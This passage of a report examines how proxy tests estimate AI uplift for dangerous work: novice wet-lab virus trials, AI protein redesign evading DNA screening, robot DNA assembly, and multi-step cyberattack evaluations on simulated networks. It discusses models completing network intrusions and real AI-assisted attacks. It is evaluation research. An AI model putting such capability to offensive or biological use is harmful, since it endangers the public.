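P is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the models as the one observed, if the models made no difference. If nine completions were distributed at random among the 153 participants, four or more would be in the model group about 76% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that standard.

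The difference between the groups came closest to significance on the task of growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But Active Site ran many such tests and did not adjust for their number, so one significant result could easily arise by chance. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

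Individual ability also mattered. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, only about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks, so the same people tended to succeed more than once. Across the whole trial, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of growing the cells successfully, while those with AI models had about 1.8 times the odds. The average result for ordinary novices may therefore be a poor guide to how an unusually able novice would perform.

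### Forecasts and sample size

Most people who predicted the results expected the models to help much more than they did. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
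|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These are median predictions for completing all three core tasks. All three groups overestimated how well novices with models would do, and the virologists also greatly overestimated how well novices without them would do. The virologists were furthest off, even though they knew the work best, but 17 people are too few to show that virologists are worse forecasters in general.

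Active Site had made a similar mistake. It assumed from its pilot work that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and it recruited enough participants to detect a difference of that size. So few people finished that the trial had much less statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

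The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it is better evidence against a very large one. An odds ratio of 4.16, as in the written study, would have raised completion to about 23%, or 3.4 times the internet group's rate. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The two studies measured different things, so their odds ratios did not have to agree, but applying the written result directly to the laboratory would have led to a prediction of far too much uplift.

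To get a more precise estimate, Active Site combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. The model uses the results on each task to help estimate the effect on the others. Active Site estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true effect was positive. Active Site chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with more completions. Even so, the interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect that would matter for safety.

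### Partial progress and a smaller trial

Active Site also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, and behind only at the final step of assembling DNA. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones, so the comparisons are not independent. Some steps also required little, such as reporting that one had started a task. A statistical analysis of how far each person got put the probability that models helped people to progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

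Partial progress could matter if people who get further in eight weeks would finish with more time, but the trial was too short to find out. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result for the whole sequence, whereas the results for smaller steps are steadier but provide less direct evidence about making a virus.

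Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem in a pilot study that it published in December 2025. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five with only the internet. According to the results table in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they did as follows:

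| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group using o1 did better, but with ten participants this is very weak evidence that the model helped. If o1 had made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

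The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy, because a trial can show little uplift when most people succeed without AI. The full sequence in Active Site's trial was so hard that hardly anyone finished it. A trial of uplift needs a task of intermediate difficulty, and the poor forecasts suggest that even experts cannot reliably predict which tasks meet that requirement.

### Why models helped less in the laboratory

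Active Site's researchers write that strong scores on written tests may overstate how much models help with physical work. This could have several causes, some of which would persist longer than others as models improve.

One possible explanation for the difference between written tasks and laboratory work is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill, which people can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. But the results for individual tasks do not fit this explanation well. Active Site had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, since it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group succeeded, and this task showed the clearest sign of a benefit from models. Models brought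 no such benefit in assembling DNA, which starts with planning at a computer.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on a lack of hands-on skill to prevent misuse. They write that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. But the trial is evidence that basic skills are not easy to pick up. About 94% of its participants did not complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

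Novices may also have asked the models poor questions. In the written study, participants received a problem already described by an expert and could pass it on to a model. In the laboratory, they first had to notice that something was wrong and then describe it themselves. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Participants who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so if poor questions were the problem, practice during the trial does not seem to have solved it.

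Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often got sequences and materials wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to request the right ones. Active Site had chosen these models partly for their high scores on written questions about this kind of task, so the scores did not guarantee good advice to a novice.

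Participants' impressions are consistent both with their asking poor questions and with the models giving bad advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Chance may also explain part of the gap, because nine completions are too few to show whether the models helped the novices moderately, had no effect or slightly hindered them. All four explanations could be partly true.

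### Errors in the plan

SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks closely at the DNA assembly task. Before any physical work, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them.

Active Site counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces. Only 12 of the group completed the task, and the count could not show whether most of the others had planned correctly and then failed for lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

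| Model group, assembling DNA | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on step, compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) on the original count.

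Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound on the rate, because people with a wrong plan might also have failed at the physical work. Those who planned well may have been more able in general. The sample is also small, and a standard 95% interval for 12 out of 29 is about 26% to 59%. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That would have doubled the success rate from 16% to 32%, but more than half of those with a good plan would still have failed.

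The recount does not change how many people succeeded, so high scores on written tests still overstated what novices could do with mid-2025 models. But it weakens the argument that written tests must overstate this because they leave out physical work. Many participants went wrong at a step that involves no physical work, and evaluators could test a model's advice on that step in writing. They would have to use the vague or incomplete questions that novices ask, since a model that answers an expert's question well may mislead a novice.

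It also gives less reason to expect the gap to last. Better written advice might not help novices much if they failed mainly for lack of hands-on skill, but if bad advice was part of the cause, a better model could help the next group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They think future trials could show more uplift. Parry and colleagues' respondents, who made their forecasts months before the recount, had expected only a small change. After learning the 2025 results, they gave a median prediction that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

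The recount covers only one task, so it does not explain why so few people produced the virus. It gives counts for the model group but not the internet group, so it cannot show whether models led to more or fewer planning errors. A newer model's better answer to an old question also does not show that the participant would have succeeded with it, and SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift" have the same problem. SecureBio has a stake in the reputation of written tests and co-wrote the study that used written tasks.

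### Repeating the trial

Another trial with newer models would be a more direct test. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues for regular trials in an essay for METR and suggests running one about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, so companies would release many models between trials. Righetti thinks this schedule makes sense only when a company can at least partly reverse a release. If a trial reveals a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall a model people have already downloaded.

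Cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is fairly simple. Finding skilled staff is harder, since four people worked on the trial full time for more than a year.

The Los Alamos researchers doubt that uplift studies can usually be large enough for significance tests, and would instead use them mainly to record where people go wrong and how AI changes what they do. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment did not have. Like SecureBio, the researchers would turn such observations into benchmarks. This would make written tests more realistic, but checking whether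 the new benchmarks predict uplift would still require a trial large enough to estimate it.

### How close the trial came to the target task

Active Site's trial was much closer to making a dangerous virus than any question set is, but it was still a proxy task. The virus used is harmless and cannot reproduce on its own, and Active Site notes that experts generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They did the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one step in the next, and Active Site had simplified the DNA assembly.

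These features made the trial easier than the target task, as a rule-out inference requires. Other features made it harder, since participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study the subject at home and could not ask another person for help. A determined attacker might have months, a partner and better AI tools. Righetti points out that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A low completion rate in the trial therefore does not rule out success by such an attacker.

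The trial also covered only one kind of danger, a novice learning to do laboratory work. Righetti expects studies of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

Even for novices, nobody has measured how well success in the trial predicts success with a dangerous virus. Most of Parry and colleagues' respondents thought the two were strongly correlated, but saw a weaker connection with actual harm. The respondents first gave a median probability of 0.3% that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's results, those who answered a second survey lowered their median to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. These figures reflect judgements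 about how far a result with a harmless virus applies to a dangerous one, which the trial could not test.

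## Harmless materials used in place of dangerous ones

In some proxy tasks, the operation is much the same as in the target task, but the material is harmless. Active Site's novices worked with a harmless virus, and OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. Similarly, in a crash test, a real car hits a wall with a dummy in the driver's seat. Engineers learn a lot about the forces on a driver, because these act on a dummy much as they do on a person, but they learn nothing about how well a driver would recover.

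When the operation is physical, a test with a harmless material avoids the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work. But it assumes that the harmless material behaves like the dangerous one in the respects that determine success or failure. That assumption is fairly doubtful when researchers redesign proteins, and much more plausible when a robot joins pieces of DNA.

### Why researchers first relied on predicted shapes

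A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order, called the protein's sequence, determines the shape into which the chain folds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A typical chain has about 300 amino acids, so there are 20³⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁹⁰. Very few of them do anything useful. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond sequence similarity* that even for a simple task, such as sticking to one particular molecule, fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ may work.

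AI design programs help researchers search this enormous space. Given the shape of an existing protein, a program can propose new sequences that should fold into roughly the same shape. In an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, company scientist Bruce Wittmann compared this to asking an image generator for a dog playing fetch, which produces a new picture of a familiar subject.

Companies that make DNA to order check each order for known hazards. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that using AI to redesign proteins could make this check less effective, and they then helped the companies reduce the problem. They worked entirely on computers, predicting the shapes of about 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins).

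The study did not establish how many of these versions would have worked. Finding out would have required making them, and every successful test would have produced a new form of a toxin. The researchers instead scored each version on the prediction program's confidence in the predicted shape and on how closely that shape matched the original's. They treated the versions that did well on both as the most likely to work. In the podcast, Wittmann emphasised "most likely", because shape determines function only approximately.

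Many proteins work only if a few amino acids sit in exactly the right places, or if part of their surface fits another molecule closely. A redesigned protein can have the right overall shape and still fail because one of these details is wrong.

### Measuring redesigned proteins

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory. The team came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and included several people from the earlier study. They chose safe proteins to stand in for the dangerous ones, redesigned the safe proteins with AI and examined whether the new versions still worked.

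They found that the programs could produce versions with predicted shapes similar to the original's, but "without necessarily retaining activity". They concluded that the programs could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Testing the redesigned proteins also took a lot of time, technical skill and money.

In the earlier study, predicted shape was itself a proxy for activity. A proxy can be informative and still mislead. Suppose, for example, that researchers redesign a safe protein 100 times, predict the shape of each version and then measure whether it works.

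| | Works | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shape matches the original | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Predicted shape differs | 1 | 39 | 40 |

Of all the versions, 16% work, compared with 25% of those with a matching shape, so predicted shape has some predictive validity. But counting every match as a working protein would give 60 when only 15 work. In this example, a mismatch is much stronger evidence that a version doesn't work than a match is that it does, because only one of the 40 versions with a different shape works.

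The NIST result weakens only the second of these uses. It means that a count of redesigned toxins with convincing predicted shapes probably overstates how many would be toxic. This matters more to anyone estimating how much danger the design programs have added than to the companies that check DNA orders, because those companies do little harm by blocking a sequence that would not have worked.

### From safe proteins to toxins

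Ikonomova and colleagues measured safe proteins to inform a judgement about dangerous ones. That judgement relies on a rule-out inference. If the programs cannot reliably redesign a safe protein, they should not be able to reliably redesign a toxin either, provided toxins are no easier to redesign.

A toxin and a harmless enzyme can pose the same kind of problem for a protein design program, because the program works from a protein's sequence and shape, and its calculations don't include whether the protein is harmful to people. As Wittmann said in the Microsoft Research podcast, "There is no bad protein. It's just a protein."

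They need not be equally difficult, though, because proteins differ in how much change they tolerate. In *Functional Profiling of Thousands of Sequence-Diverse Protease Homologs with GROQ-seq*, McLellan, Ikonomova and colleagues (2026) measured the activity of 11,722 versions of a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. Some were natural relatives of a well-known protease, and others were versions that AI had shortened. On average, the versions shared only 41% of their amino acids with the well-known protease, yet some very different ones could still cut the same target.

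The natural relatives show that a protein's function can survive large changes to its sequence. Evolution had already tested them, though, so they do not show that an AI program could produce equally different versions that work. If a toxin also tolerated such large changes and the safe stand-ins tolerated only smaller ones, tests on the stand-ins would make the toxin look harder to redesign than it is. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing several safe proteins of different kinds, but they cannot eliminate it without testing the toxin.

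The assumption is also more plausible for some dangers than for others. Abel and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the NIST study, recommend using safe stand-ins where possible. They think toxins are the best starting point for methods that predict what a protein does, because scientists understand fairly well how a toxin's structure produces its effect. It is much harder to predict whether a protein would help a pathogen suppress the immune system, because that depends on how the pathogen and its host interact. A safe protein in a test tube is therefore a more convincing substitute for a toxin with one well-understood action than for a viral protein with several functions inside a living body.

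The word "reliably" also limits the conclusion. A program that usually fails may sometimes succeed, and the NIST team did not claim that success was impossible. Someone relying on an occasional success would still have to find out which version had worked, which is the slow and expensive part. The finding is therefore better evidence that redesigning a toxin was difficult in practice than that it was impossible.

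It is also getting old. In another version of their abstract, Ikonomova and colleagues limit the conclusion to design programs in common use in early 2024, when they began the study. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who worked on both studies, said in the October 2025 podcast that the programs used in the computer study were already two years old and that such work should be repeated about every six months. In May 2026, Abel and colleagues wrote that AI programs already produce working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones. Their examples include gene-editing enzymes and luciferases, the enzymes that make fireflies glow.

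Those successes are consistent with the NIST study. A scientist who wants a new enzyme can try many designs and keep the best, whereas Ikonomova and colleagues asked whether programs could dependably rewrite a particular protein. But the successes are a good reason not to apply a result from early 2024 to the programs of late 2026. The NIST team offered its methods and test proteins as a general benchmark, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements with newer programs. Comparing their results may be difficult because tests of protein function are hard to standardise between laboratories, as Abel and colleagues point out.

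### A robot assembling harmless DNA

AI succeeded on the safe material in SecureBio's robot test, in which models write code for joining pieces of DNA. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents the test as one of three tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark. A scoring program checks, among other things, whether the code runs in a simulator, moves the right liquids and calculates the right volumes.

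Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, and at least two years of programming, averaged 20% on this task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% on every attempt. The gap probably exaggerates the models' advantage in biology, because Liu and colleagues found programming mistakes in several of the biologists' answers across the benchmark and suspect that its focus on coding held them back.

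A perfect score in a simulator does not prove that real DNA would join up, so the team also ran the procedure in a laboratory. According to SecureBio, the researchers did this in June 2025 and chose OpenAI's o4-mini because it did well on the benchmark and interpreted images well. They used a commercial kit that came with harmless DNA.

A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials, the starting concentrations of DNA and live photographs of the robot's work surface. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. When the robot's software rejected the code, the assistant passed on the exact error message, and the model fixed the problem on its next attempt. Once the software accepted the code, the assistant ran it unchanged. The researchers did this three times, and sequencing showed that the DNA had joined correctly each time.

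The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator, though the comparison is inexact because the laboratory used a different robot from the one in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues think the model did worse in the simulator because it did not always check its own work there, although it could have, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept reporting errors until none were left. If so, weak elicitation made the simulated test understate the model's ability. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, written tests overstated ability, since good scores did not lead to more novices finishing the work.

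Three successes show that the model could do this, but not how reliably. A method that works only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Applying this result to dangerous DNA requires a rule-in inference, which holds only if the dangerous material is no harder to work with than the safe one. That assumption is reasonable for joining DNA, because the robot moves liquid the same way whatever the DNA encodes, and the chemical reaction does not depend on whether the finished sequence is harmful. The checks therefore support the claim that o4-mini could have directed the same step with similar pieces of dangerous DNA.

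"Similar" is an important qualification because this DNA was probably an easy case. The manufacturer supplies it as a positive control, a sample that should join correctly if the kit is working. Assembling the complete genetic sequence of a virus is a bigger job and could go wrong in ways that these checks would not reveal.

The claim also covers only one step. The researchers already had the DNA, the robot and a laboratory, and the assistant could describe the set-up accurately. SecureBio itself says the results do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

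The DNA result is easier to extend to dangerous material than the protein result, but it supports a smaller claim. Joining DNA is a standard procedure that works in much the same way for many sequences, so a harmless sample can represent a dangerous one. A protein's function depends on its particular details, which a substitute may lack.

### Images that the law forbids

In many countries it is a crime to produce sexual imagery of children, even to test a safeguard. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied whether removing pictures of children from an image model's training data would prevent it from producing such imagery. As a stand-in, they tested whether the model could combine two harmless concepts, a child and glasses, because they expected the forbidden imagery to depend on a similar ability.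 They concluded that the safeguard offered limited protection at best. But they acknowledged that their test covered only pictures with faces, and that the forbidden imagery is more complex, so a model's ability to produce it may differ. They could not check their assumption because doing so would have been illegal where they work.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse imagery. Authorised testers could then check how well a model's results on a harmless substitute predict its results on the real test.

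## Testing the parts of a cyberattack or of self-replication

Some dangerous tasks consist of many steps that are each harmless to test alone. Breaking into a company's network, for instance, may involve finding a vulnerable machine, taking control of it and moving on to others. Evaluators can test each step on their own computers and then infer how likely a model is to complete the whole attack.

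### From the steps to the whole

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are statistically independent and a single failure ends the attempt, the model's chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If the model has three tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.1³ of the time, or once in a thousand. The chance of completing the task is then 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. For n steps, r tries per step and a chance p of success on each try, the formula is

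P(all steps) = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

An evaluator could therefore conclude from the same ten scores that the model usually fails or that it almost always succeeds.

Extra tries help only if a model that has failed once might succeed the next time. A model that fails because it doesn't know something will probably fail again. A failed try may also alert someone, who then stops the attempt. Failures can also cluster on the same networks. If a model fails every step on one network in ten and passes every step on the other nine, it will score 90% on each step and also complete the whole task 90% of the time.

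| Assumption | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step, independent failures | 35% |
| Three tries per step, independent failures | 99% |
| Three tries per step, but a model that fails a step once always fails it | 35% |
| Three tries per step, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempt | 58% |
| One try per step, with all failures on the same tenth of networks | 90% |

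If a model gets one try at each of ten steps and scores 90% on each, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same attempts. The rate would be 0% if every attempt failed at exactly one step and the failures were spread evenly across the ten steps.

The calculation also assumes that the list of steps is complete. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a security company that tests AI models, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but if such tests miss these failures, they should make a model look more dangerous than it is.

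A model's failure at one step rules out the full capability only if that step is necessary. Otherwise, the model may reach the same goal by another route.

### Security puzzles and simulated networks

Cybersecurity is a good field for checking this kind of inference because evaluators can test both the parts of an attack and something close to a whole one. They test the parts with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". To approximate a whole attack, they build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack.

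The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses both. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even expert-level puzzles test only "specific skills in isolation". AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It published these results in April 2026 and, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the following month:

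| Model | Isolated tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 73% on expert-level puzzles | 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 100% on the six longest tasks | 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 100% on five of the six longest tasks | 3 of 10 runs |

Performance on the isolated tasks was a poor guide to how often a model would finish. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as an expert-level puzzle, with one try at each, Mythos Preview would have finished about one run in 24,000 in April. It finished three in ten, presumably because many steps were easier and it could try again when something failed. In May, the isolated tasks gave too high an estimate. Nearly perfect scores on the longest tasks suggested that the two models would finish almost every run, but they finished only 60% and 30% of their runs.

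Small differences in a model's success rate per step become large differences in how often it completes a long chain. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Evaluators would need about 900 attempts by each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 96.3% from 98.4%, but AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Ten runs on the network are also too few to estimate the completion rate precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

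Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on single tasks and on scenarios with many stages:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the older model's score on the scenarios, although the older model had already done well on two of the three kinds of single task. Astra got perfect scores on those two kinds of task but did not come close to a perfect score on the scenarios.

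Astra's 59% is an average over repeated attempts, and Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. The average matters more if a failure gets the attacker caught, but an attacker who can start again needs only one success. When Meta tested Code World Model, it used the more pessimistic measure and counted a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, because real attackers have multiple opportunities.

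Puzzles give a rough idea of how models rank, but they can overstate some models' abilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's tests of models that anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI couldn't tell whether models that failed on the network lacked a skill or couldn't keep a plan going for long enough.

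### Partial progress

Evaluators can learn more about where a model fails by helping it past the steps it can't do. Meta did this with ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the result of that step and let it try the next. In their best attempts, the four models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but none took over a machine, so the share of steps completed greatly overstates how close a model is to a full break-in.

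Partial scores can still give an early warning. It is hard to forecast from completed attacks alone while every model scores zero, and observational scaling laws share this limitation. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps before any model had finished the attack.

Without such help, an early failure can hide a model's ability to do later steps. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. The following month, a newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten runs.

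A rule-out inference also requires knowing which tasks are easier for a model, and this is hard to judge. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, and groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges (17%) than on the easy ones (14%). Failing an "easy" challenge was therefore weak evidence that a model would fail a "hard" one.

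### A harder network

AISI's latest result, published on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, comes from a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

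GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier done better than any other model in AISI's comparison on The Last Ones, nearly completing the full attack. An evaluator who inferred from this that it could break into a better-protected network would have been wrong about Zero Energy. AISI, which had spent five months building that network, erred in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

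Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest that the model's true success rate on this network is above about 78%. The network had the same weaknesses in all 12 runs, so the results are much poorer evidence of how often the model would succeed against other companies.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that one of those weaknesses was an accidental misconfiguration, which gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

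The test could also understate the danger in other ways. AISI noted that the model might do better with better software around it, a larger budget or a human guiding it. The simulated company also lacked the old and forgotten systems that real organisations have, which may be easier to attack.

### Active defenders

The most important thing missing from both simulated networks is people who respond to an attack. On The Last Ones, models were not penalized for setting off security alerts, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms.

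*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into two organisations. One, a water facility, quickly isolated the testers and shut down the attempt, while the other, a government organisation, failed to act on its alerts. The outcomes differed largely because of what the defenders did once the testers were inside, though two cases are too few to show how often defenders succeed.

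Defenders also make retries less useful, because each failed try gives them another chance to notice the attacker. In the ten-step example, giving each failure a 50% chance of ending the attempt lowered the success rate from 99% to 58%. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its large improvement on other tasks may overstate how much better it would do against an alert security team.

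In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders because models are close to solving all existing puzzles. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might beat one security team and lose to another, so a single score would mean less than it does on a fixed puzzle.

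### Comparison with reported attacks

People already use AI in real cyberattacks, so researchers can compare test results with real attacks, which they cannot yet do for biological weapons. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND used results from puzzles to predict that unskilled novices would be able to attack many unpatched systems very soon, if they could not already. In an earlier RAND study, people using chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder puzzles, even with eight hours. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run software itself, it solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total.

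*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 3 November. At the time, AI was uncovering a growing number of vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

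*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The NCSC thought that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks had become faster, more thorough and cheaper. AI agents search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and are cheap to run in large numbers.

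These events fit AISI's inference from The Last Ones that a model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. They also fit the RAND prediction, except that the NCSC did not establish that the attackers were novices. But they do not test the inference from Zero Energy to real companies. In that test, AISI saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, while the NCSC described attackers using ready-made software with cheap open models or resold access to other models.

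The NCSC's evidence is also biased, because the NCSC can only report attacks that someone noticed. It described the AI-assisted attacks as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that this might change. If some attackers already use AI more quietly, their attacks are less likely to appear in its reports.

On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title refers to what AI can do, while the agency's report from a week earlier was about what attackers were doing. The two seem to conflict, but the strongest models may be able to do much more than attackers have yet used them for.

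Tests on simulated networks can also understate the risk to a country, because they measure the chance of breaking into a particular network, and many criminals don't care which organisation they break into. If a model succeeded against only 1% of organisations, someone who used it against 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided that the attempts were independent. Successful attacks could therefore rise sharply even if the model had a low score on a simulated network, especially if it is cheap to run.

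### Self-replication

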